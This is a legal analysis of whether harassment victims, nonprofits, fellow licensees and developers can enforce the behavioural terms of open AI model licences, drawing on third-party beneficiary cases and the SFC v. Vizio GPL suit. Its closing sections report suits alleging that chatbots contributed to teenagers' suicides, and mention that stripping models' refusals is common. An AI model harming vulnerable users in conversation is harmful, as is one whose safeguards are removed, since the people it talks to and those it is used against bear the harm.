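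Goldman, in *Lawsuit Over Google Ads for Mobile Services Dismissed Per 230*, objects to treating a ban on users' conduct as the company's assurance that the conduct won't occur. He is right that a ban normally gives no such assurance, but his objection doesn't help a user who promised to obey the ban.

### Claims against the person who broke the rules

A Connecticut case, *Doe v. Oliver*, comes closest to the victim's claim against the harasser. A mother and daughter alleged that Lisa Oliver had sent an offensive email to about 31 addresses, including the mother's employer. Oliver's contract with her internet provider banned harmful or objectionable content, and the mother sued her for breaching it.

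The court rejected that claim in 2003. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), it held that the victim of an offensive email isn't a beneficiary of the sender's contract unless the contract expressly makes her one. This is one ruling by a state trial court, and a California court needn't follow it. The requirement of express language is also hard to reconcile with *Goonewardene*, under which courts consider the circumstances in which the parties made the contract as well as its wording. But the facts are uncomfortably close to those of the five-party case.

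In *Jackson v. American Plaza* (2009), a federal court in New York applied California law to a dispute between two users of Craigslist, the classified-ads site. Real estate brokers accused a competitor of posting the same apartments over and over, in breach of the site's terms. They asked for an injunction as beneficiaries of the competitor's agreement with Craigslist. Proskauer's *No Third Party Beneficiary Status Under Craigslist Terms of Use* (2009) gives four reasons why the judge thought they would probably lose:

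- The terms described an agreement between "you and craigslist", with rights and duties only for those two.
- A dissatisfied user's "only recourse" was to stop using the site.
- Craigslist asked users to report violations to it, which strongly suggested that it didn't want them to sue.
- The rule against repetitive posts protected Craigslist's own equipment from overload.

The last reason wouldn't apply to a ban on harassment.

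Another user, the World of Warcraft player Antonio Hernandez, had more support from the company that wrote the rules. He sued IGE, which sold the game's virtual gold for real money. The terms set by Blizzard, the game's maker, banned this trade. Fortune's *Virtual Worlds Real Litigation* (2007) reports his allegation that IGE contracted with hundreds of "gold farmers", some of whom spent 14 hours a day or more collecting gold. A court filing in *Hernandez v. Internet Gaming Entertainment, Ltd et al* lists breach of a third-party beneficiary contract as his first claim. He argued that the ban existed so that players like him could enjoy a game free of gold sellers.

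Virtually Blind's *Hernandez v. IGE Class Action Litigation Update* notes that Blizzard's terms, unlike many standard contracts, did not disclaim third-party rights, and that Blizzard had publicly supported the suit's goals. But the case settled in 2008 without a ruling on Hernandez's theory. Duranske (2008) explains in *Hernandez v. IGE Settles* that the American company Hernandez had sued promised not to sell gold for five years, although it said it had already sold the business. Gold remained on sale at IGE's website. Duranske thought the claim had been a "semi-longshot" but would have had a real chance if Blizzard had told the court that it meant its terms to benefit players.

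Even beneficiaries named in a contract may be unable to enforce it if it only repeats a statute. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a California county sued nine drug companies for overcharging clinics that served the poor. Federal law capped the prices, and each company had signed a standard agreement with the government to respect the caps. Because the law gave the clinics no right to sue, the county sued for breach of the agreements, which named the clinics as recipients of the discounts.

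The Supreme Court ruled against the county without dissent. The agreements had no negotiable terms and only recorded the companies' duties under the statute, so a suit on the contract was in effect a suit to enforce the statute. Congress had put a federal agency in charge, and lawsuits by thousands of clinics could have produced conflicting results. The court left open whether an agency could write a contract that authorizes outsiders to sue.

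*Astra* isn't a blanket bar on outsiders enforcing standard-form contracts. A model license is a private contract, and most behavioral terms don't come from a federal program. But the case would be a problem for an outsider who relies on OpenRAIL-M's first restriction, which bans any unlawful use. If the law that the user broke gives the outsider no right to sue, a defendant could cite *Astra* to argue that she can't gain that right through a license that merely requires the user to obey that law.

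### The victim's claim against the harasser

Suppose the harasser clicked "I agree" on OtherCorp's download page, and OtherCorp's terms contain OpenRAIL-M's restrictions. He has then promised OtherCorp not to use the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Suppose also that California law applies, although OpenRAIL-M doesn't choose a governing law. The victim would have to prove that the harasser accepted the terms, just as OtherCorp would, because a beneficiary's rights are no greater than the promisee's.

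The harassment victim can easily meet the first element of *Goonewardene*, because the harasser wouldn't have used the model to send her abusive posts if he had kept his promise.

The victim's best argument on motivating purpose is that the ban makes little sense unless it protects people like her. The harasser runs the model on his own computer, so his posts don't burden OtherCorp's servers the way repetitive ads burdened Craigslist's. The model is free, so his posts don't cost OtherCorp sales either. The word "others" refers to the people he might abuse. *Goonewardene* requires only "a" motivating purpose, so the victim could meet that requirement even if the developer also wanted good publicity.

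The harasser would reply that the developer was protecting itself. A list of forbidden uses lets a developer distance itself from abuse and blame users. Mitchell wondered how much OpenRAIL-M was meant to express ethical concern rather than to take action against unethical uses. OtherCorp's purpose is even less clear, because it had to include the ban to comply with the developer's license. Altour likewise hired ADP to help it meet its own legal duties, and the court didn't treat that as a purpose to benefit employees.

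The victim can answer that the flow-down clause exists to preserve the ban as the model changes hands, so OtherCorp adopted the developer's purpose when it copied the wording. This seems a fair reading, though a court would have to infer what OtherCorp wanted from text that someone else wrote. Her case would be stronger if OtherCorp had publicly supported the restrictions, or was willing to tell the court that it did, as Hernandez's supporters hoped Blizzard would.

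Section 302 refers to the promisee's intention to confer a benefit, and the court in *Lucas* considered what the client wanted from the lawyer, so it shouldn't matter much that the harasser had no wish to benefit her.

The third element is harder for her. She would compare herself to the heirs in *Lucas*, because nobody else is likely to enforce the promise. Altour had a financial reason to sue ADP, but OtherCorp and the developer have lost nothing and have little to gain by suing. If only they can sue, the harasser can break his promise with almost no risk. He would respond that both companies still exist and could sue, whereas the client in *Lucas* was dead. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the ban would protect anyone when neither company has much reason to enforce it.

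His better reply concerns the scale of the liability. The same clause covers disparagement, which is often legal. If everyone a user disparages can sue for breach of contract, a restaurant owner could sue a customer who used the model to write a harsh but honest review, even though defamation law would protect the customer. A company that built a chatbot on the model might face claims from anyone the chatbot insulted. Few businesses would accept that risk when comparable models are available under Apache 2.0. Developers use open licenses to encourage people to adopt their models, so these lawsuits could defeat one of the license's purposes.

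Licensors also seem to have wanted to keep enforcement for themselves, since OpenRAIL-M's preamble mentions enforcement only by the licensor. A judge could conclude that anyone who accepted those terms expected claims only from a licensor. The Llama terms are worse for the victim because Meta decides whether to terminate and asks people to report violations to it. Craigslist's terms have a similar combination, and Meta's control over the response recalls *Socoma*.

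A court could let some outsiders sue and not others, because *Goonewardene* requires it to consider whether the proposed lawsuit fits the contract. It could allow a claim by someone whom the user deliberately and repeatedly targeted but refuse one by an annoyed restaurant owner. Liability for targeted harassment would fall on the person who chose to commit it, with no obvious burden on the licensor. The victim of such harassment has a respectable argument under OpenRAIL-M, but she would more likely lose than win, because the preamble mentions only the licensor and no court has yet upheld a comparable claim.

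The answer would differ for other restrictions. The ban on giving medical advice fairly clearly benefits the patient who receives the advice and relies on it. A duty to disclose that a machine wrote a text benefits all readers, so a court would have trouble deciding which of them could sue.

A victim who wins might gain little. California courts rarely award damages for emotional distress in contract cases, and distress may be most of her loss. She could claim provable financial losses, such as lost work, or ask for an injunction. But an injunction restricting the harasser's speech would raise the same free-speech objections as one a licensor requested. She might also have to accept the contract's other terms. According to a later Virtually Blind update, IGE argued that a player who sued as a beneficiary was bound by the arbitration clause in Blizzard's terms.

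An outsider could lose her rights before she used them. Section 1559 lets the parties rescind the contract, and under the Restatement they can generally change a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary relies on the promise, accepts it at the parties' request or sues. A licensor can also easily make an exception to its own ban, as Meta did when it allowed American defense contractors to use Llama. Someone hoping to enforce a ban on military use could find that the licensor had already waived it.

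### Fellow licensees, the nonprofit and the developer

Another user of the same model has a contract with the developer or OtherCorp, but that doesn't create one with the harasser, because each user normally makes a separate agreement with the licensor. English law may offer an exception. In 1897 the House of Lords held that yacht owners who had each accepted a club's racing rules had a contract with one another, so an owner whose yacht sank in a collision could sue the owner who caused it. But those rules expressly made a competitor liable for damage to others. OpenRAIL-M, by contrast, describes rights and duties between "You" and the licensor, and a user has no obvious reason to think he is promising anything to the others.

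A fellow licensee would also struggle to show any benefit. World of Warcraft players share one game world, so gold selling could spoil it for Hernandez. People who download an open-weight model each run their own copy, and one person's abuse doesn't make another's copy work any worse. The abuse might hurt the model's reputation, but only incidentally. A fellow licensee whom the harasser targets has a better claim, but only because she is a victim.

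Someone who sues for source code under the GPL can show a clearer benefit, because they would receive the code. The Software Freedom Conservancy has made that argument as a buyer of televisions in its case against the manufacturer Vizio. A licensee who sues to enforce a ban on harassment against another licensee would receive nothing comparable.

The nonprofit has the weakest beneficiary claim. It wants the ban to work and has spent staff time on the case, but OpenRAIL-M's restrictions don't exist to save researchers money. Downloading the model would put it in the same position as any other licensee. It would do better to obtain someone else's claim, because the holder of a contract claim can generally transfer it. The California Supreme Court held that an injured person couldn't sue as a beneficiary of the wrongdoer's insurance contract when the insurer refused to settle, but could sue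 if the insured person assigned that claim. A transfer from OtherCorp would avoid the beneficiary question, but the nonprofit would receive only OtherCorp's claim, which involves little or no financial loss.

The developer is also an outsider to the harasser's contract with OtherCorp, but it has the best prospects of any outsider. It wrote the restrictions and required OtherCorp to make them enforceable. The preamble refers to enforcement by the licensor, so letting the developer sue would clearly serve the original license's objectives. *Goonewardene* cites a 1937 case in which a landowner could sue a drilling company for draining its oil, as a beneficiary of the company's obligations under a lease and sublease. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a chain of contracts needn't defeat the claim. The developer would still have to show that OtherCorp's own agreement was meant to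 benefit the developer, which would be easier if the agreement mentioned it.

### Claims against the developer or OtherCorp

The victim's contract claim against the developer almost certainly fails. In the license, users make promises to the developer, which gives them permission to use the model but promises almost nothing about misuse. Meta, for example, reserves the right to terminate a license for misuse, but under *Wal-Mart* that right does not oblige it to do so.

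A direct promise to the victim would be different, because her claim would rest on that promise, not the license. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman said that Yahoo had promised to remove offensive material her ex-boyfriend had posted about her. The Ninth Circuit held that the federal law protecting websites from liability for other people's posts didn't rule out a claim based on such a promise. Similarly, if a developer told the victim that it would demand that the harasser delete the model, she might be able to enforce that promise.

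OtherCorp's position is weaker because it is both a licensee of the original model and the licensor of its own version. It promised the developer to include the restrictions and "require" its users to comply with them. The victim can therefore point to a promise by OtherCorp, which the factory workers couldn't do with Wal-Mart.

But if OtherCorp included the restrictions, it has kept the first part of its promise. Under *Balsam*'s reasoning, the ban on harassment is then the harasser's obligation, not OtherCorp's. The duty to "require" compliance is too vague to show that OtherCorp had to pursue him. The argument about unlimited liability is also much stronger here than in a claim against the harasser, because OtherCorp would be liable for the conduct of everyone who downloaded a free model. It's hard to believe a company reasonably expected to take on that risk by accepting a license.

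If OtherCorp left the restrictions out, it broke its promise to the developer. But the victim would have to prove that the omission caused her harm. A man willing to send a stream of abuse would probably have clicked through a ban on harassment and sent the messages anyway.

Companies can respond to beneficiary claims by changing their contracts. Proskauer advised website owners to adopt the features that had protected Craigslist. In *Google Not Liable for False Ads* (2009), Goldman went further and recommended shortening the lists of banned conduct, partly because they lead to misdirected lawsuits. A ruling in the victim's favor could therefore prompt cautious developers to disclaim outsiders' rights or drop their behavioral terms. Developers who want victims to be able to sue can grant that right expressly.

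## Buyers and nonprofits who sued under the GPL

No court has decided whether an outsider can enforce the behavioral terms of a model license, but a California court has spent years on a similar question about the GPL. The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), which bought Vizio televisions, is suing the company for the source code of the software inside them. It is suing as a customer and does not rely on any copyright in that software. A win for SFC would show that people other than the licensor can enforce at least some terms of a public license. It would help some claimants against AI companies and users much more than others, because the GPL requires a company to provide source code, while behavioral terms forbid conduct.

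### The televisions and the complaint

Vizio's televisions run on Linux and other free software. Version 2 of the GPL covers most of it, and the related LGPL covers some of the libraries. A company that distributes GPL software in executable form must supply the source code with it or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to give the source code to "any third party".

PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* (2026) sets out the history as SFC alleges it. An SFC employee bought a Vizio television in March 2018 and found no source code in the box. SFC complained in August, and during 2019 Vizio sent six sets of code that it described as complete. SFC found that none of them would fully compile into a working program, and it sent Vizio a detailed report each time. In its last message, in January 2020, Vizio said it hoped its chip supplier would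 have more to offer within weeks. SFC wrote six more times over the next five months and got no reply. In July 2021 it bought three more models, and none came with source code.

Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) sued Vizio in Orange County Superior Court on October 19, 2021, for breach of contract and a declaration of its rights. It asked for no money. According to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*, SFC wants specific performance, meaning delivery of the complete source code. That remedy suits the claim because it would be hard to put a price on code that Vizio should have given away.

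Vizio has commercial reasons to resist releasing its source code. According to SFC's amended complaint, Vizio made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and viewer data in 2022, compared with $15 million from selling hardware. With the source code, outside programmers could study the parts of the system that track what people watch and write versions without them. Walmart, which bought Vizio in December 2024, wanted its advertising business.

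SFC's claim depends on treating the GPL as a contract. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021), a commentary on the original filing, explains that SFC presents the license as an ordinary exchange in which the programmers gave Vizio permission to copy and change their software, and Vizio promised to pass on the source code. SFC says it is a third-party beneficiary of that promise. If Vizio made no such promise, a buyer would have none to enforce.

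### Vizio's preemption argument

In November 2021 Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law completely preempted it. Vizio said the source code requirement governs how companies copy and distribute software, so enforcing it means exercising a copyright, which only the copyright holder may do.

Judge Josephine Staton rejected this argument in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying a work, but it doesn't give anyone a right to receive source code. She thought such a right looked like "the very opposite" of what copyright protects. The promise to supply code was therefore the "extra element" that keeps copyright law from preempting a contract claim.

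Vizio also cited the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the World of Warcraft bot. Staton read that ruling as presuming that breaking a license is usually just a breach of contract, and she described the source code requirement as a covenant. Her description is open to question because the GPL allows distribution "provided that" the company supplies the code, and the Federal Circuit treated those words as creating a condition in the model-train case.

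A term can be both a condition and a promise, and SFC needs the requirement to supply the code to be a promise. If it were only a condition, a company that didn't supply the code would lose its permission to distribute Linux, and the programmers could sue it for infringement, but the company would owe the buyer nothing.

Staton had decided only which court should hear the case, so Vizio raised preemption again in state court. Judge Sandy Leal rejected the argument on December 29, 2023, for much the same reasons. An appeals court could still disagree with both judges.

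### Who the GPL's supporters said could enforce it

Vizio's other main argument in 2023 was that the GPL has no third-party beneficiaries, and its best evidence came from the license's own supporters. The Free Software Foundation publishes the GPL and has maintained an FAQ about its licenses for nearly 25 years. Vizio called the Foundation the "ultimate authority" on the GPL and argued that the Foundation had said only copyright holders can enforce it. Vizio also quoted Bradley Kühn, one of SFC's leaders, who had written that copyright rules were "the only remedy" and that only copyright holders and their agents could enforce the license.

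This evidence was awkward for SFC because the *Goonewardene* test depends partly on what the contracting parties could reasonably expect. If the license's publisher and SFC's own staff thought that only copyright holders could sue, Vizio could reasonably have thought so too.

In *FSF to be deposed in SFC v Vizio updates relevant FAQ entry*, the Foundation accused Vizio of exploiting the list "to the detriment of software freedom". It also revised the entry. Its executive director, Zoë Kooyman, testified in May 2025. She has said that users "should be free to enforce their right to source code" through any available legal route.

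A revision made during a lawsuit is poor evidence of what anyone expected when Vizio began using the software. But Vizio's evidence also has a gap, because the Foundation wrote the license, while Vizio's contract is with the people who own the software. Linux alone had an estimated 20,000 or more contributors by 2020, and one organization's web page can't establish what they all intended. A statement about enforcing a copyright also doesn't settle who can enforce a contract. Kühn's remark is harder for SFC to explain, because he ruled out other remedies.

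Judge Leal refused to dismiss the beneficiary claim, leaving a trial to resolve whether SFC was a beneficiary. She found "no exclusionary language in the GPLs" and no evidence from the Foundation on that point, according to PPC Land. She also quoted the license's preamble and its source code requirement, according to the notes to an account by the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

### Three rulings in three months

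SFC also tried to win without a trial. In March 2024, the judge declined to rule that Vizio owed SFC source code, partly because SFC had asked about only one of the ways the license lets a company supply the code. SFC later filed another motion, based on both the beneficiary claim and a claim that it had its own contract with Vizio.

A menu on Vizio's televisions acknowledges the GPL software and offers the source code on request. Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) argues that its systems administrator, Paul Visscher, accepted this offer by asking for the code. According to SFC's *People are talking about the Vizio suit!* (2025), requesting the code in response to an offer under the license creates a contract that obliges the seller to provide it. If that is right, SFC doesn't need to be a beneficiary of anyone else's contract.

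On December 4, 2025, Judge Leal issued a tentative ruling, which is non-binding and tells the lawyers which way a judge is leaning before they argue. She leaned toward SFC on the direct contract and against it on the beneficiary claim, mainly on procedural grounds, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025).

A tentative ruling can change, as another motion in the same case shows. Vizio had asked the judge to hold that the licenses don't require it to help owners put modified software back on a television and keep the television working. Kühn (2025) told SFC's supporters in *Watch a hearing in SFC's Vizio Case live right now* that the judge had tentatively denied the motion before the hearing, but she granted it on December 23.

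In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), an Orange County Superior Court judge concluded that the GPL does not require Vizio to make reinstallation possible. SFC had relied on the GPL's definition of source code, which includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". The judge read those words as helping people obtain and revise the code "for use in other applications". She reasoned that the GPL's drafters could easily have written a reinstallation requirement if they had wanted one, and that a court should add an unwritten term only when it is obviously necessary. Vizio had pointed out that the next version of the GPL does contain such a requirement for some products.

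Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) responded that SFC had never taken the position the judge rejected. This is only partly convincing, because SFC had said in a written answer during the case that a skilled person should be able to install the software on the same device with all its original features. The judge thought this answer raised the issue. Even if SFC now wins the source code, owners may still be unable to run an improved version on their own televisions.

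The order was only a partial defeat for SFC, because Judge Leal also wrote that Vizio must make the source code available so that SFC or "other third parties" can readily obtain and modify it. However, Vizio's motion did not address who could sue if the company failed to do so.

She returned to that question on February 17, 2026, and left both theories for a jury, so her leaning in December never became a decision. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that the beneficiary claim depends partly on disputed evidence about the license's intent and scope. On the direct contract claim, the parties disagree about who asked for the code and when. The firm adds that SFC may struggle to prove harm because it wants to promote open-source principles rather than recover money, though the court could still order Vizio to provide the code.

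The court had set the trial for January 12, 2026. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) explained that it was delayed because an older case needed more time for its own jury trial. The next date was August 10, but no report of an August trial or verdict has appeared, nor has any announcement explaining a postponement. By September, Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) gave the trial date only as "late 2026", and in early December it still listed the case as ongoing.

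### Customers who sued in France and Germany

Customers elsewhere had already used the GPL against their suppliers. In 2000 the French adult-training organization AFPA ordered computer equipment for its classrooms from EDU 4. The equipment came with VNC, a GPL-licensed program for controlling one computer from another. EDU 4 had removed the copyright notices and license text and did not provide the source code. In September 2009 the Paris appeal court held that EDU 4 had failed to meet its contractual obligations to AFPA.

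The court treated the GPL violations as a failure to deliver what EDU 4's supply contract with AFPA required. It didn't have to decide whether someone without such a contract could enforce the license. The ruling is therefore narrower than free software supporters claimed when they welcomed it as proof that users, and not just programmers, could enforce the GPL.

A business that orders a chatbot from OtherCorp could make a similar argument if OtherCorp supplied a model without its required license. The buyer would be complaining about a defective product and might lose money if it had to replace the model. The harassment victim bought nothing from OtherCorp, so the French ruling does not help her.

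In the German case, the software developer Sebastian Steck bought a home router made by the Berlin company AVM and asked for the source code of its LGPL libraries, including the scripts for compiling and installing modified versions. He considered what AVM sent him incomplete, and in 2023 he sued in Berlin with SFC's support. AVM then supplied the missing material and paid his legal costs, so the court never ruled on whether a buyer is entitled to the material.

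Steck got what he wanted without a precedent because AVM could end the dispute by sending some files. A harasser can promise to stop, but he can't take back messages people have already read.

### A duty to deliver and a duty to refrain

The software company SonarSource, in *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL*, uses a cake delivery to illustrate third-party rights. If someone pays a baker to deliver a cake to his mother and it never arrives, the mother can sue the baker. The GPL's source code requirement is similar in form, since it also involves something to hand over and someone to receive it.

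A ban on harassment is more like a tenant's promise to a landlord not to play loud music at night. The neighbors benefit, and the landlord may have asked for it entirely for their sake, but the promise doesn't identify which neighbors it protects or indicate that they can sue. The harassment ban has the same omissions, which make a victim's claim harder to prove, though not hopeless.

The GPL's promise to offer source code to "any third party" gives SFC clear evidence that outsiders were meant to receive something. The victim lacks such evidence because OpenRAIL-M mentions "others" only as people whom the user must not harass. The county in *Astra* lost even though the contract named its clinics, but that contract only repeated a statute, and no statute requires Vizio to publish its code.

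Liability is also easier to limit when the duty is to deliver something. Vizio could satisfy every owner of a given TV model by posting one complete set of source code, so letting thousands of buyers sue wouldn't multiply its costs the way letting thousands of harassment victims sue would. That difference is one reason a court might refuse harassment claims under *Goonewardene*.

A buyer's claim is also easier to prove. The buyer can ask for the source code and show the court that nothing arrived, or that the files won't compile. A victim of harassment has to trace the abusive posts to a person, the model he used and a license he accepted. Courts can also supervise an order to deliver source code more easily than an order to refrain from some behavior, because an expert can check whether the code is complete.

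The GPL also does not restrict how software is used. Version 2 states that activities other than copying, distribution and modification "are outside its scope", so someone can use GPL software to write abusive messages without breaking the license. A ruling on Vizio's duty to supply code therefore can't directly decide whether an outsider may enforce a limit on use.

One part of SFC's complaint comes closer to the victim's position. The GPL forbids distributors to impose further restrictions on the rights of people who receive the software. Vizio's terms of service require arbitration and waive class actions, and SFC argues that both break this rule. If a court let a buyer enforce Vizio's promise not to add restrictions, the victim could cite the decision as an example of an outsider enforcing a promise not to do something under a public license. However, a distributor that adds restrictions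 imposes them on its own customers, so the people with a claim are easier to identify than the victims of a harasser, who can target anyone.

### What a win for SFC would do for AI claimants

SFC could win on some of the legal points in its case without winning on the others. The table compares how much each point would help the harassment victim with how much it would help a person who receives a model or program and is owed a copy of the license or the source code.

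| Point decided for SFC | Harassment victim | Recipient owed a license copy or source code |
|---|---|---|
| A public license can contain enforceable promises | Helps | Helps |
| Copyright law doesn't preempt an outsider's contract claim | Helps, though a ban on harassment already had a good chance of surviving preemption | Helps |
| Outsiders can have rights even if the license doesn't mention lawsuits by them | Helps, but OpenRAIL-M's preamble mentions enforcement by the licensor | Helps |
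| People who receive the software are intended beneficiaries | Doesn't help | Helps most |
| Asking for something a company has offered creates a contract | Helps only if a company made her an offer | Helps if the distributor made an offer |
| The court can order delivery | Helps little | Helps |

If courts follow SFC's theory, BigScience's promise ("You agree not to use") would help an outsider sue more than BigCode's express condition would, even though it is a weak basis for a copyright claim. A careful developer could use both kinds of wording in the same license.

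The GPL also gives an outsider a stronger basis for suing than a model license does, because nobody seriously doubts that copyright protects Linux. Vizio needed the programmers' permission and made its promise in return. Copyright may not protect model weights, so someone who gets them from a mirror may need no permission. A win for SFC wouldn't solve that problem for either the victim or the recipient.

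A recipient's rights could still help the nonprofit in the five-party case. OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms require a distributor to give recipients a copy of the license. If OtherCorp left it out, the nonprofit could download OtherCorp's version and ask for the license. If OtherCorp refused, the nonprofit could sue as the beneficiary of OtherCorp's promise to the developer. Its position would be much closer to SFC's than to the victim's, because it would be asking for something the distributor had agreed to give recipients.

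OtherCorp could object that the nonprofit has lost nothing, because it can read the license on BigScience's website. The nonprofit would do better to ask the court to make OtherCorp attach the license to the download page. Later users would then see the restrictions before downloading the model, which would make it easier for OtherCorp or the developer to prove a contract with them. But a court might decide that the nonprofit is entitled only to the one copy it is owed. Even a broader order would not stop a harasser who had already downloaded the model.

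People who are owed source code would gain more, though this has little to do with behavioral terms. Companies sometimes sell AI products that include GPL software, and a buyer could demand the code for that part. PPC Land notes that LG, Samsung and Roku also use Linux in their television systems, and Washington (2026), in *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard*, sees a possible effect on carmakers. The code might let the buyer inspect or repair the product, but it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the model inside it.

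OpenRAIL-M's rule on machine-written text falls between the two kinds of duty, because it forbids publishing such text without telling readers where it came from and so in effect requires the publisher to give notice. A reader who sued could use SFC's case to answer the objection that too many people would be entitled to sue, since "any third party" is as wide a class as a contract can describe. But the GPL's written offer entitles only people who ask for the code to a copy, and a reader who doesn't know that a machine wrote the text has no reason to ask.

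The direct-contract theory could help the victim in one unusual situation. If a developer announced that it would terminate the license of any user shown to have harassed someone, a victim who sent the proof could argue that she had accepted the developer's offer. Her claim would be against the developer for failing to terminate the license, and the harasser would still have his copy of the model.

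Even a clear win at trial would have limited authority, because a jury's verdict binds only SFC and Vizio, and other California courts don't have to follow a trial judge's rulings. A published appellate decision would have far more authority, but getting one could take years.

A defeat for SFC could matter more to the victim than a victory. If SFC lost because the jury didn't believe its account of who requested the code, or because of what the Foundation and Kühn had written about the GPL, the result would have little bearing on model licenses. But if an appeal court held that a promise to provide source code to "any third party" gives no third party a right to sue, someone whom OpenRAIL-M describes only as one of the "others" would find it very hard to persuade a California judge that she can enforce the license.

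## Claims under other law by victims, nonprofits and public authorities

The victim in the five-party case can sue the harasser under tort law and several statutes, regardless of what he agreed to in the license, and she doesn't have to prove which model wrote the posts. Claims against the developer or OtherCorp are harder, and either side can use the license as evidence in those cases.

### Claims against the harasser

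In California, the victim of a stream of abusive posts would most naturally sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She must prove that the harasser's conduct was outrageous, that he meant to distress her or recklessly ignored the risk, and that she suffered severe distress. She can add a defamation claim if the posts contain false statements of fact that damage her reputation. A court can award damages for distress on either claim, but would rarely do so for breach of contract.

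She may care more about making him stop. A California court can issue a civil harassment restraining order against someone whose deliberate course of conduct would cause a reasonable person substantial emotional distress and serves no legitimate purpose. She needs clear and convincing evidence, and the order can last up to five years. Unlike an order under the license, it covers his conduct toward her no matter which tool he uses. Disobeying it is a crime. But the statute excludes constitutionally protected speech, so it wouldn't help the restaurant owner against a harsh but honest review.

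The victim also has to find the harasser. If he posted anonymously, she can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the website or internet provider to identify him. In a 2008 libel case, a California appeal court required the claimant to produce enough evidence to support her claim before she could learn an anonymous poster's identity. The posts the nonprofit saved would help the victim meet that requirement, even if nobody could trace them to a model.

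### Fake intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The victim has more specific claims if the harasser used an image model to make fake nudes of her. Section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code lets the person depicted sue someone who creates and deliberately discloses such an image when he knew, or should have known, that she didn't consent. She can choose statutory damages instead of proving her losses, and a 2025 amendment raised the maximum to $50,000, or $250,000 if he acted with malice. A 2022 federal law lets her claim $150,000 for the disclosure of intimate images. But its text doesn't mention AI, so a defendant could argue that it covers only real images.

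The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, expressly covers AI-made images but gives victims no right to sue. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. When the person published is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

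Since May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. If a website ignores a request, the victim can complain to the FTC but can't sue the website under the Act.

These rules apply to publishing images, so someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private doesn't break them. The Act requires websites to take down the published image, but it doesn't require sites hosting the model that produced it to take down the weights.

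Victims find it harder to bring claims against the businesses that make these images for paying customers. In an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), the city attorney, David Chiu, said victims had found "virtually no legal recourse", partly because it is almost impossible to work out which website generated an image.

### Negligence and product liability claims against the developer

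The developer has more money than the harasser and is easier to find. To win a negligence claim, the victim would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her harm. California law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's wrongdoing. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that a duty to protect usually requires a special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils. But everyone must take reasonable care not to create risks by their own conduct, and the victim would argue that the developer created a risk by releasing a model with poor safeguards.

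Causation would be hard to prove in a case about text, because the harasser could have typed the abuse himself or used another model. A victim of fake nudes has a stronger case, since few people could make a convincing one by hand. She can also cite Stability AI's filtering of its training data, which would let a court compare a careless developer with a more careful one. The developer could still reply that several other models would have worked just as well for the abuser.

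A product liability claim needs no contract, and California has allowed injured bystanders to bring one since 1969. The victim could try to show that the model's design was defective because its risks outweighed its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

Courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

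The case also concerned a hosted service that the company controlled until the boy's death. An open-weight developer could argue that OtherCorp or the harasser had changed its product. That argument is weaker if the change was foreseeable. Removing a model's refusals is a well-known practice, and Meta's policy forbids it. Product liability also applies mainly to businesses that supply products commercially, so it covers Meta more readily than a research collaboration such as BigScience.

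### License terms as evidence and as a defense

A license's ban on harassment helps a victim prove that the developer foresaw harassment. This matters in a negligence case because a careless party may still be liable when someone else's later wrongdoing was foreseeable. But a developer can foresee misuse without being careless about it, just as a company that sells kitchen knives can foresee a stabbing.

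The developer would present the same list as a precaution, since it told users what they must not do. The victim could answer that an unenforced warning was a poor precaution, and the lack of any known lawsuit over behavioral terms would support her. Her case would be stronger if she could prove that someone had reported this harasser to the developer and received no reply. Even then, she would have to show that a reply would have helped when he already had the weights.

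Dropping its list of prohibited uses would do little to protect a developer from claims that it knew of the risks, because those risks are already public. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) cites a September 2022 magazine article about uncensored uses of AI image generators. A developer that released an image model today could hardly claim not to know that such models can be used to make fake nudes.

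AI companies have already used their terms as a defense in cases about hosted services. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of the service. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer responded that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI designed it to work.

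That defense would be less useful against the harassment victim than against Adam's parents. Adam was both the user and the person harmed, so OpenAI could blame him for breaking its rules, although California lets minors cancel most of their contracts. The harassment victim broke no rule and never accepted the developer's disclaimers of liability.

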